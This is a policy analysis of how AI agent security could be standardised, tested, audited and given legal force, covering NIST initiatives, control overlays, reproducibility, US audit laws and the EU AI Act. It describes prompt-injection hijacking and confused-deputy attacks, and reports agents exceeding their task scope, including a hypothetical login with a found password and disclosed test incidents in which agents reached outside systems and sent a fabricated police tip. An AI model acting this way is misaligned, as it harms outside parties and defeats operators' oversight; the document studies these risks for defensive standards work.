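CAISI's request about security covers three kinds of risk: attacks on a model during training or use, deliberately planted backdoors, and harm from models that nobody has tampered with. The third includes specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the literal wording of a goal in a way its users didn't want. Because no attacker is involved, the request also covers part of what earlier sections called safety.

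The main measurement question is how to test agents comparably when not every threat applies to every agent. If an assistant can't send anything, testing whether an attacker can make it forward contracts would waste the laboratory's time. But if each agent gets its own test, buyers can't compare the results. Drafters could write a separate test for each permission and require only the tests for permissions the agent has.

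Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report that respondents widely agree that agents bring novel threats, that these threats hold back adoption, and that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. The points of agreement in their abstract don't include how to measure an agent's security. In its response, Anthropic asked for work on terminology and "measurement infrastructure", which suggests that at least one large developer doesn't think existing tests are enough.

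### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

In February 2026, CAISI and NIST launched a programme on standards for agents. NIST gave a commercial reason for it: if people don't trust agents, or agents from different companies can't work together, fewer people will use them. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) has three pillars:

- **Industry-led standards.** NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards, and writes voluntary guidelines that industry can use in its own standards. It also takes part in the international bodies.
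- **Community-led protocols.** A protocol here is a set of shared rules for how agents communicate with tools and with each other. NIST looks for obstacles to compatible protocols, and the National Science Foundation funds work on the security of open-source ones.
- **Research.** NIST studies how agents can prove their identity, and develops security evaluations to inform protocols and "consumer comparison".

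Like a published ranking, consumer comparison doesn't need a pass mark. The initiative doesn't itself impose any requirements on agents.

### Giving an agent its own identity

NIST has made the most visible progress on identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the paper is about how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with limited supervision. Authentication establishes which agent is making a request, and authorisation determines whether to allow it.

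The paper drew more than 600 responses. In a blog post that used them, NIST argued that many of the problems with agents have affected identity systems for decades. On 27 October 2026, Booth, Fisher and two co-authors followed this with ten design tenets, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a person should be involved when the stakes are higher. Its actions should be logged in a tamper-evident record that it can't alter.

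The most useful of these ideas for someone drafting a standard is to separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it attempts. If hidden instructions cause an email assistant to try to forward a contract, the request goes to a separate program, which checks a fixed rule and refuses. The rule gives the same result every time, whatever the hidden instructions say. An assessor can test that program like any other access control, without knowing how often attacks on the model succeed.

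A fixed rule can still fail if it checks the wrong identity. Suppose a scheduling agent has no access to the contracts folder, but asks the email assistant, which has access, to attach a contract to an invitation. If the rule checks only the assistant's permissions, the scheduling agent gets a file it could not have opened itself. Security engineers call this a confused deputy attack. To prevent it, the assistant has to pass on the requester's identity, and the rule has to check that identity too. The tenets combine several measures against this attack, including least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs.

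NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. The tenets will guide a series of demonstrations, and the NCCoE plans to finish with a practice guide. In mid-November, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page still described a draft project description as something to come. ("SI" is the new official term for AI.)

### The control overlays

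NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. NIST also publishes baselines, which select controls from the catalogue for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. An overlay adapts a baseline to a particular kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as "fully-specified" sets of controls, enhancements and supplementary guidance.

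The overlay project began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), with a concept paper in August 2025. NIST renamed it on 20 October 2026. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed use cases: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and controls for developers.

That page has no public draft of either agent overlay. Its only overlay text is an annotated outline for predictive AI, from January 2026. In May, NIST expected to publish a draft of the predictive overlay that summer, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026), but the page listed none when NIST updated it in October. Slides from NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026) show a four-volume series planned for 2026 to early 2027, with agents covered in the last volume.

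NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) assumes that an organisation already has the moderate baseline in place, although NIST invited other suggestions. A federal agency may well have that baseline, but a ten-person company that sells an email assistant probably doesn't. If the agent overlays make the same assumption, the company would have to meet a large set of ordinary controls before starting on the ones for agents.

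### Adapting one control

Least privilege, control AC-6 in the catalogue, shows what an agent overlay could add. The control allows only the access needed for assigned tasks and applies to "users (or processes acting on behalf of users)", so its wording already covers agents.

An ordinary mail program deletes a message when its user clicks a button. An agent with permission to delete can use it whenever the model decides to, perhaps because of a message from a stranger. A permission that is harmless in the mail program may therefore be too broad for the agent. The table shows how a drafter might adapt the control. (The right-hand column and its numbers are invented, since NIST hasn't published its version.)

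| What the control has to settle | Ordinary mail program | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the permission | The employee | The assistant, under its own account |
| What it covers | The whole mailbox | For a summary of today's mail, reading messages received today |
| How long it lasts | Until the employee leaves | 15 minutes |
| How often somebody reviews it | Every year | Every month, and whenever the assistant gets a new tool |

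The last row corresponds to an enhancement of AC-6 in which NIST leaves the review frequency blank. Each organisation normally sets the frequency itself, but an overlay can set it for a whole class of systems. This is the most direct way for NIST to put a number into an agent requirement.

To check the adapted control, an assessor uses the assistant's credential for the summary task to try to read yesterday's mail, delete a message and send one. The mail server should refuse all three requests. She then waits 16 minutes and tries to read today's mail, which the server should also refuse.

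The check is weaker when the task requires a dangerous permission. If the employee asks the assistant to answer a customer's question about a contract, the assistant has to read the contract and send an email. The control allows both because the task needs them, but together they also let the assistant email the contract to a thief. The overlay could restrict the recipient to the customer who asked, and an assessor can check that too, but someone has to think of each such restriction in advance.

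### Other requirements an assessor can check

A standard could specify several other controls for agents in much the same way. ETSI's baseline standard already requires minimal permissions, though not specifically for agents. The numbers below are again invented.

| Requirement | Test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent has a unique identity | Have two agents edit the same file, and check that the file server's log names the right one each time | Whether either agent should have edited it |
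| The operator can revoke an agent's access within 60 seconds | Revoke it in the middle of a task and time the first refusal | Whether the operator will notice a reason to revoke it |
| The log is complete, and the agent can't change it | Carry out 100 known actions, count the entries, then try to alter one from the agent's account | Whether anybody reads the log |
| A person approves every payment | Have the agent attempt 50 payments and check that none goes through without approval | Whether the person looks at what she approves |

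The reliability of a log depends partly on which system keeps it. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga recommends relying on the log of the system that receives the agent's requests, and treating the agent's own account of its actions as a claim rather than evidence. His company sells security services, but the advice is sound because a fault that makes an agent act incorrectly can also corrupt its account of what it did.

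Human approval is the easiest of these requirements to meet without gaining much security. A person who gets 300 requests a day and has approved every one for a month will probably stop reading them. A laboratory could measure this by adding 20 wrong payment requests to the real ones and counting how many the person rejects. The result would depend on the person and her workload as much as on the product. A standard could still limit the number of approvals per hour, or require approval only for named actions such as payments and deletions, so that people have fewer requests to read.

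### Staying within the task

Scope compliance means an agent does only what its task authorises, even when its permissions allow more. Suppose an employee tells the email assistant to sort out the invoices from March. The assistant files most of them and deletes two duplicates. One invoice is missing, so it writes to the supplier to ask for a copy. When the supplier doesn't answer, the assistant finds a password in an old email and logs in to the supplier's website to download the invoice.

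Nearly everyone would say the login was out of scope. People would disagree about the email to the supplier, and some would object to the deletions. The employee said only "sort out the invoices" and didn't mention any of these actions, so a laboratory can't report a rate of scope violations until somebody decides which of them count.

Three US agencies have come close to specifying what counts as a control incident. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise "explicit or implicit" policies, controls or security measures the operator imposed to define the scope of the task or ensure human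 oversight.

This definition is good enough for deciding which events to report, but it has two problems as the basis for a test. First, two assessors can read the same log and disagree about what was significant or which policies were implicit. Second, the definition depends on why the agent acted. "Uninstructed" excludes anything that an attacker got the agent to do, so if the assistant forwards a contract because of hidden instructions, it has not caused a control incident, but if it forwards the same contract unprompted, it may have. A laboratory can see in a log that the assistant forwarded the contract, but it may not be able to tell why.

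A drafter could avoid both problems by listing the forbidden actions for each test task, such as logging in with passwords the user didn't supply, messaging outsiders, or changing anything outside the invoices folder. Different laboratories could then score the same run the same way. But the list would cover only the violations its writer thought of, and the main purpose of the test is to detect agents finishing tasks in unexpected ways.

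An agent can pass a test made up of short tasks and still be likely to commit a violation in a long one. Suppose a laboratory runs 300 tasks of ten actions each and sees no violations. By the rule of thumb for events that never occur in a test, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1% per action. At that rate, the chance of at least one violation in a 1,000-action job would be 63%.

Even this calculation assumes that the thousandth action is as safe as the first. An agent that has spent six hours failing to find an invoice is in a situation that no ten-action test creates, and it may be more likely to try the old password. The laboratory therefore has to test long runs. To rule out a violation rate above 1% per run, it needs about 300 runs of 1,000 actions without a violation. A person who took five seconds to judge each of the 300,000 actions would need more than 400 hours. A program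 could do it faster, but if it wrongly flagged one action in 10,000, it would raise about 30 false alarms.

### Many agents at once

CAISI asked separately about threats to multi-agent systems, but left that question out of its nine priorities. Tests for these systems are harder to write because an agent's behaviour depends partly on the other agents it interacts with. Five agents form 10 pairs and 50 form 1,225, not counting groups of three or more.

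Some of the other agents will also belong to other companies. Suppose a company's purchasing agent negotiates with suppliers' sales agents. A laboratory can test the purchasing agent against the current sales agents, but a supplier can later replace its agent without telling anyone. The test result may then no longer apply, even though the purchasing agent hasn't changed.

A standard could specify a fixed set of reference agents for such tests, including some that lie, repeat planted instructions or ask for access they shouldn't have. This would make results comparable between laboratories, but developers could train their agents against the set, as they could with a fixed list of attacks.

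An assessor can check identity and permissions however many agents there are, by confirming that every message carries its sender's identity and that no agent gains access by asking another. But there is no agreed method for predicting whether 50 agents that each follow their own rules will together do something none of their operators wanted.

### When agents under test reached outside systems

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing. Mitiga's co-founder gives this figure in TechRadar but, by his own tally, puts the real number at more than 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party, such as the AI platform Hugging Face or the Australian government's Medicare portal.

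Neither number measures scope compliance. They differ partly because nobody has agreed on what counts as one incident. Both lack a count of the runs in which an incident could have occurred. A company that looks harder for incidents, or discloses more of them, will also appear to have worse agents.

A test's result also depends on the instructions given to the agent. In Anthropic's case, a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet, while the models had been told that they were in an offline simulation. An agent that attacks a real company it was told was simulated has not clearly disobeyed its instructions. A standard test of scope compliance would have to specify what the agent is told about its surroundings, and someone would have to verify that it is true.

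So the test environment needs its own specification, and much of it can be written now. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists measures from the October document that the specification could include. Operators should use infrastructure for only one test where possible, and allow network access only to approved addresses, through a gateway they monitor. They should define each agent's intended boundaries, and can place canaries (decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them) outside those boundaries. Before restarting agents after an incident, they should confirm that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work.

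An assessor can check most of this before the test begins by trying to reach an address that isn't on the approved list, touching a canary to see whether the alarm sounds, and switching off a monitor to see whether the agents stop. The agencies also want senior leaders to be satisfied with the level of risk before a run starts. This is a process requirement, and a signature would meet it.

A specification could set time limits that the agencies' practices, as reported, leave out. Anthropic said a fabricated tip that one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July went undetected for 72 days. A laboratory that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no record to examine. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there. The specification could require laboratories to keep logs for a year and to notify outside parties within, say, three days of discovering that an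 agent has reached those parties' systems. An auditor could check both requirements from the dates.

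## Who can verify that a system meets a standard?

Certification bodies can already check how a company manages its AI. Finding anyone who can vouch for how well a model resists attack is much harder. Laboratories can run the tests, but nobody has shown that different laboratories would get the same result. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, report that there are not yet criteria or institutions for accrediting or certifying AI evaluators. Illinois and California nevertheless passed laws on AI audits in 2026, but none of these laws names a particular standard for the auditor to apply.

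### The chain of checks

Suppose the email company claims that its assistant meets a standard. Several parties could stand behind that claim, and each has a standard for its own work:

| Who | What they do | Standard for doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Declares that the product conforms, and keeps the evidence | ISO/IEC 17050 |
| Testing laboratory | Runs the tests and reports the results | ISO/IEC 17025 |
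| Product certification body | Reviews the results and decides whether the product conforms | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Management-system certification body | Audits the organisation | ISO/IEC 17021-1, plus ISO/IEC 42006 for AI |
| Accreditor | Checks that laboratories and certification bodies are competent | ISO/IEC 17011 |

A developer's own declaration costs little and is enough for many ordinary products, but the developer gains from a favourable result. Using an outside laboratory reduces that problem, and a separate certification body keeps the people who ran the test from also deciding whether the system meets the standard. Buyers can't tell a good laboratory from a bad one, so an accreditor checks that laboratories are competent.

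Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025 applies to a list of specific tests, called the laboratory's scope. A laboratory accredited to measure radio interference can't cite that accreditation for its tests of agent hijacking. To add hijacking to its scope, it would have to show that its method is suitable, estimate the measurement uncertainty, and compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can. It would also have to write the method itself and persuade the accreditor that it works, whereas a laboratory testing cryptographic modules can use 182 pages of agreed test requirements.

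Kalkar and colleagues point out that showing an evaluator can apply a method properly doesn't show that the method supports the conclusion. For example, testing a system against a fixed list of old attacks would not provide good evidence about new ones, even if the evaluator were accredited.

### What a management-system certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are the most developed part of this chain for AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue them, including what their auditors need to know about AI. The auditors read policies, interview staff, and follow a sample of decisions through the records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter annual audits in between.

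If the email company has a certificate, a buyer can reasonably believe that somebody there is responsible for AI risks and that the company assesses those risks and checks its own procedures. The buyer should also read the scope printed on the certificate, because a company can certify one department and leave out the one that builds the assistant.

The certificate doesn't show how often hidden instructions succeed against the assistant. The company could hold one even if 40% of these attacks succeeded, as long as it had assessed the risk and recorded a decision to accept it. An auditor who noticed that rate might well question the decision, but the audit doesn't have to include a test attack. The model inside the assistant may also come from a supplier whose work the auditor never sees.

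### Five laboratories and one assistant

To find out whether a test method is reproducible, an organiser sends the same item to several laboratories, which all follow the same written instructions. The organiser then compares how much each laboratory's results vary when it repeats the test with how much results vary between laboratories.

Suppose five laboratories test one frozen version of the email assistant for hijacking. Each makes 5,000 attempts, then does it all again. (The results are invented.)

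| Laboratory | First run | Second run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1% | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| B | 1.8% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| C | 2.4% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| D | 5.9% | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| E | 3.0% | 2.6% | 2.8% |

Any one of these laboratories would think its measurement was very good. The standard deviation within a laboratory, called the repeatability, is only about 0.2 percentage points. The reproducibility also includes the differences between laboratories:

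reproducibility variance = repeatability variance + between-laboratory variance

In this example, the variance is roughly 0.04 + 2.97 = 3.01, so the standard deviation is 1.7 points, about eight times the repeatability. If the pass mark were 3%, the assistant would pass at four laboratories and fail at the fifth. More attempts at each laboratory would hardly reduce the variance, because nearly all of it comes from differences between laboratories.

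In a chemistry comparison, the organiser would suspect that laboratory D had made a mistake, and might exclude its results as an outlier. In a security comparison, D may have the best attackers, and its 6.1% may be closest to the risk the company should worry about. D's judge may also be counting harmless replies as successful attacks, so the organiser would have to read D's transcripts to interpret the result. Excluding D automatically would make the method look more reproducible, but could discard the results of the most capable laboratory.

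The same kind of exercise, called proficiency testing, can test laboratories instead of the method. The organiser already knows the right answer and checks which laboratories get it. Nobody knows the true attack success rate of a real assistant, so the organiser would need a reference system with known weaknesses.

### The joint tests by government institutes

The nearest AI equivalent is a series of joint exercises by the international network of government AI institutes. In the first, in November 2024, the US, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They examined its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text. None of these is a security property, but testing the same model on the same topics was a sensible way to find where the institutes' methods differed.

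The second exercise covered two open-weight models, ten languages and more than 6,000 translated prompts, including attempts to jailbreak the models. A language model and human reviewers both judged the answers. The safeguards' effectiveness varied with the language and the type of harm, and the language model's reliability as a judge varied too. This is useful to anyone who tests only in English, but different institutes handled different languages, so a difference between two results could come from the language, the translation or the testers.

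The third exercise, in 2025, moved on to agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cybersecurity, with tasks from public benchmarks. The organisers concentrated on problems of method rather than the models' scores, and they were probably right to address method first. These exercises therefore don't replace the invented table above. A drafter still needs a figure for how much two competent laboratories' results will differ when they attack the same agent.

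### What forensic science had to learn

Of the models Kalkar and colleagues consider from outside AI, forensic science is the most useful for measurement. Forensic laboratories had trained staff and procedures long before anyone systematically checked whether some of their methods worked. In 2016, the US president's council of science advisers concluded that bite-mark analysis did not meet the scientific standard for validity, though courts had accepted it for decades. Even an honest, experienced examiner who followed the procedure exactly could match the wrong person.

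Forensic science now has "scientific foundation reviews", which examine the evidence for a method, what it can do, and the conditions under which it works. It also has proficiency tests for the people who apply the methods. Kalkar and colleagues want both for AI. Where possible, they would hide the proficiency tests among an evaluator's ordinary cases, so that she doesn't know when somebody is checking her. (Language models are not the only ones who may behave differently in a test.)

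Independent verification organisations (IVOs) would be licensed outside bodies that assess whether an AI system meets stated criteria. Under one proposal, a standards body would divide the criteria into those that evaluators can already verify and those that have no reliable verification method. IVOs would start with the first group, and further obligations would be phased in as researchers validated methods for the second. If a client asked a question that no validated method could answer, the IVO would have to disclose that.

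For the email assistant, the first group could include unique identities, a complete log and minimal permissions. Deception and resistance to new hijacking attacks would go in the second. Kalkar and colleagues don't sort particular criteria this way, and people would disagree about the hard cases. For example, one laboratory can measure an attack success rate under a fixed budget, but the invented comparison above shows why that may not be enough.

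They would also let an IVO report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding. Otherwise, a company could avoid a bad result by withholding records. An evaluator could also report this finding when a model detects that it is being tested.

Another problem is that AI companies choose and pay their own evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could go to another. They propose that companies pay into a compulsory fund and that a separate administrator assign the evaluators. This system would need several institutions that don't exist yet, and the researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they may have an interest in a larger market. But the problem they describe is real, and the 2026 laws mostly leave it in place.

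### Which standard the 2026 audit laws require

| Law | Who has to have an audit | When it applies | What the auditor has to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million | From 2028, every year | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | State agency sets the rules for IVOs by 1 January 2028 | Methods that each IVO proposes in its application |
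| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but AI auditors have to register | From 2029 | "Widely recognized industry standards", if appropriate ones are available |

Illinois has the only compulsory audit of the three. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls its law the first such law in the United States. WTTW's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that, while the bill was in committee, the Republican leader in the state senate said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from being the auditor. Legislators then added rules on who qualifies. A representative of TechNet, an industry group, still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications.

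The objection is partly right. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors with technical expertise in the safety of these models, but its list of definitions doesn't include "generally accepted auditing standards". The phrase comes from financial auditing, where it means rules for planning an audit, gathering evidence and reporting. Such rules could make two audits equally thorough, but they can't establish what rate of successful attacks is too high.

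The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, which largely means whether it has written, published and followed its own safety framework. The framework has to describe the developer's approach to incorporating national and international standards, but the Act doesn't say which ones. A developer with a vague framework will therefore find it easier to pass than one that committed to a specific number. The auditor has to report on compliance and on the developer's internal controls. The Act doesn't require her to test a model, though Kalkar and colleagues describe these as audits for "catastrophic risk assessments".

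The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but it can't make payment depend on the result, and neither can have a financial interest in the other. The developer can restrict note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to read the material on its premises. Those limits protect trade secrets, but they will make it hard for anyone else to check the auditor's work.

California's SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organizations (IVOs). Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), each applicant proposes the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use. The state agency must consider existing standards when it sets its criteria, but two designated IVOs could still measure the same property differently. The law explicitly makes hiring an IVO voluntary.

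According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier draft of the bill would have had a state commission develop standards for assessing AI systems. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that a draft also provided for assessments against an "advanced safety standard". Neither idea survived. The loss seems small, since a commission with a deadline and no reliable test methods might have written a bad standard that every auditor then had to use.

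AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029 if they sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors can't assess their own earlier work, and their reports must describe what they didn't assess and any material gaps in the evidence. These disclosures could do more good than the requirement on standards, which applies only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", because many properties of a model have no appropriate standards.

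The version history in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the legislature relaxed a useful requirement. A draft would have made auditors provide documents substantiating any claim that their methods were accurate, reliable or valid. The final law requires only "a description of the basis" for such claims, which an auditor can write in a paragraph. Substantiating a claim might take an interlaboratory comparison.

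More laws may follow. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation, told MLex (2026) that California's laws are a first step towards audit requirements. Kalkar and colleagues list a federal bill, the FRONTIER AI Act, that would require assessments of the largest developers every six months. They also list a pilot in Connecticut with up to five IVOs.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Unless all six companies are audited against the same standard, two of them could keep the promise to hire an auditor with audits that have little in common. Kalkar and colleagues see the accord as an endorsement of self-regulation and fear that it will devalue independent verification.

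Outsiders, including independent laboratories, would at least need to read the standard auditors use before they could check whether a system meets it. In August, the White House declined to publish a separate voluntary framework for evaluating models, according to Fortune (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules".

### When the certified system changes every month

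Suppose a laboratory tests the email assistant in January, and the company receives a certificate in March. The company updates the assistant every month, so the version on sale in March is two updates newer than the one tested. If each update had a 5% chance of pushing the assistant below the pass mark, the chance of at least one such update in a year would be 46%.

Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to the version, the components and the conditions of use in the record. If the developer deploys an updated model, or makes a substantial change to the technology around it, somebody has to reassess the finding. This is strict, but an update doesn't make all the evidence equally doubtful. The table is one way to sort it:

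| Evidence | After the company retrains the model | After it lets the assistant browse the web |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Still stands, if the company followed its procedure for changes | Still stands, on the same condition |
| Test showing that the mail server refuses to delete messages | Still stands, if the server and permissions are the same | Still stands for mail, but the new tool needs its own test |
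| Hash of the model file | Lapses, so the company has to release a new one | Still stands, if the file is the same |
| Differential privacy guarantee | Needs recalculating if the retraining used personal data | Still stands for the original training data |
| Attack success rate | Lapses | Lapses, because web pages can now contain hidden instructions |

The attack success rate gives a buyer the most information about the model, but it becomes outdated first. Evidence from ordinary software and the company's procedures stays valid longest.

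In conventional certification, the amount of retesting after an update depends on what changed. A FIPS 140-3 certificate, for example, lists particular versions of a cryptographic module, and a changed module needs more retesting the more the change affects security. This works because an engineer can usually trace which functions a change touches. Retraining an AI model can alter millions of weights at once. A company that retrains a model only to improve its French may also change how the model treats instructions in an email, and reviewing a list of changes cannot rule that out.

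The documents on AI are vague about when a changed system must be tested or audited again. ETSI only recommends retesting after a major update, and the European draft for high-risk systems has a heading on when to test. In Illinois, a "substantially modified" model requires a new transparency report but not a new audit, and each developer describes in its own framework how it decides which changes are substantial. Kalkar and colleagues put the average time between model releases at leading laboratories at about two months, so a laboratory could release six models between yearly audits.

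A standard could be more exact without requiring a full test every month. It could name the events that always trigger one, such as a new underlying model, a new tool, a wider permission or the removal of a filter. For other updates, it could require a short test. Suppose the certified rate was 0.5%, and after each update a laboratory makes 300 attempts and orders a full test if five or more succeed. If the rate hasn't changed, this will happen about 2% of the time, or roughly once in four or five years of monthly updates. If the rate has risen to 3%, the short test will catch it about 95% of the time. It will usually miss a rise to 1%, which it catches less than one time in five. (These figures assume independent attempts of the same kind as in the original test.)

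The email company may not know when to run even the short test. If it rents its model, the supplier can change the model under the same model name. A certificate would then have to depend on a contract that requires the supplier to keep a fixed version available or give notice before replacing it.

Evidence can also lapse when nothing in the product has changed. If a new attack that works on most assistants is published in April, the success rates measured in January are out of date for all of them. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want evaluators to revise or retire methods when new evidence shows that the methods miss something, but they don't specify how often. A certificate could carry an expiry date, but a new attack can appear the day after a laboratory signs it, so the certification body would also need the power to suspend the certificate until the laboratory has tested the product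 against the new attack.

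## How does a voluntary standard acquire legal force?

A voluntary standard acquires legal force when something binding refers to it, such as a statute, a purchasing contract or, in the EU, a citation in the Official Journal. By early December 2026, the European Commission had cited one standard under the AI Act, and it covers how a company manages quality. No standard for the security of an AI system has that status yet.

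### From Article 15 to the Official Journal

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph also requires them to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance, using technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". The Act sets no numerical threshold. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, but these cover cybersecurity only if it counts among "other relevant performance metrics".

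Since 1985, legislators have set the essential requirements in European product law, and standards bodies have filled in the technical detail. In September 2025, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry, and the European Commission explained the steps in its reply.

| Step | Who takes it | Where AI cybersecurity stands |
|---|---|---|
| Set the essential requirement | European Parliament and Council | Article 15 |
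| Request a standard | Commission | Request in 2023, amended in 2025 |
| Draft it and collect comments | CEN-CENELEC | prEN 18282, open for comment from 7 May 2026 |
| Assess the finished text | Commission | No finished text yet |
| Cite it in the Official Journal | Commission | Not yet |

At the time of the reply, seven Commission officials were observers on the drafting committee. They explain the law to the drafters but don't vote or write the text.

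The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, to write standards for the AI Act. A company that meets ETSI's baseline standard, EN 304 223, therefore gets no presumption of conformity under the Act, even though the standard carries the same "EN" prefix as theirs.

### What a citation changes

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. If an authority doubts that the applicant-ranking program can withstand hidden instructions in CVs, the provider can show that it met a cited standard, and the authority then has to show that the program still falls short of the law. Without a cited standard to rely on, the provider would have to persuade the authority that its defences are appropriate.

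The presumption applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission's standardisation request states this limit, and an annex to each cited standard matches the standard's clauses to articles of the Act.

The presumption also begins when the Commission cites a standard, not when the standard is published. In July 2026, BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) described the new quality management standard as providing the presumption, but the Commission didn't cite that standard until October.

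Harmonised standards remain voluntary after citation, but the AI Act gives providers of biometric systems an extra reason to use them. A provider that has applied them can assess its own product. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside assessor that a government has designated. Providers of systems for the other high-risk uses listed in the Act, including the applicant-ranking program, assess their own products either way.

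Providers can also satisfy Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, such as software and connected devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that a high-risk AI system that meets the act's essential cybersecurity requirements counts as meeting those of Article 15, as far as the maker's declaration of conformity covers them. The first European standard supporting the act came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. This route saves providers some duplicate paperwork, but it doesn't supply the missing number, because the act also requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity.

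### A timetable that slipped

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission makes its first request, before the AI Act is law |
| August 2025 | The standards are due, but none is ready |
| October 2025 | CEN-CENELEC adopts emergency measures |
| 30 October 2025 | prEN 18286, on quality management, goes out for comment |
| 7 May 2026 | prEN 18282, on cybersecurity, goes out for comment |
| July 2026 | CEN-CENELEC publishes EN 18286, and the Omnibus takes effect |
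| 14 October 2026 | The citation of EN 18286 takes effect |
| 12 January 2027 | Expected publication of the cybersecurity standard |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in regulated products, such as lifts |

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the emergency measures. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the outcome of the comment round, called the enquiry, was positive, CEN-CENELEC could skip the usual formal vote. It aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

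Skipping the vote saves time but removes a chance to fix the text. CEN-CENELEC said the committee would address comments from the enquiry in the next version of each standard. If, for example, a national body had pointed out that the acceptance criteria in prEN 18282 were too vague, the first edition could still be published unchanged.

The legislators then postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses by 16 months and those for regulated products by a year, through a July 2026 regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its recitals give the late standards and the late appointment of national authorities as reasons. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to expect a further extension, because the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

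The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its publication. If the cybersecurity standard appears in January 2027 and the Commission cites it as quickly, providers of recruitment software will have only about eight months to apply it before their duties begin. The Commission may well take longer to assess a standard on resistance to attack than one on management.

Some providers won't have to comply when the new dates arrive. The Omnibus confirms that if one unit of a type and model was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, further units don't have to comply until the design changes significantly. A company could therefore start selling its applicant-ranking program in November 2027 and keep selling it without meeting Article 15. Settling how much retraining counts as a significant design change is likely to be expensive.

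### The one cited standard

EN 18286 sets requirements for the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act makes compulsory for providers. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reported its approval in June. The standard's catalogue entry shows that a vote closed on 11 June, which suggests that it didn't use the shortcut. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July.

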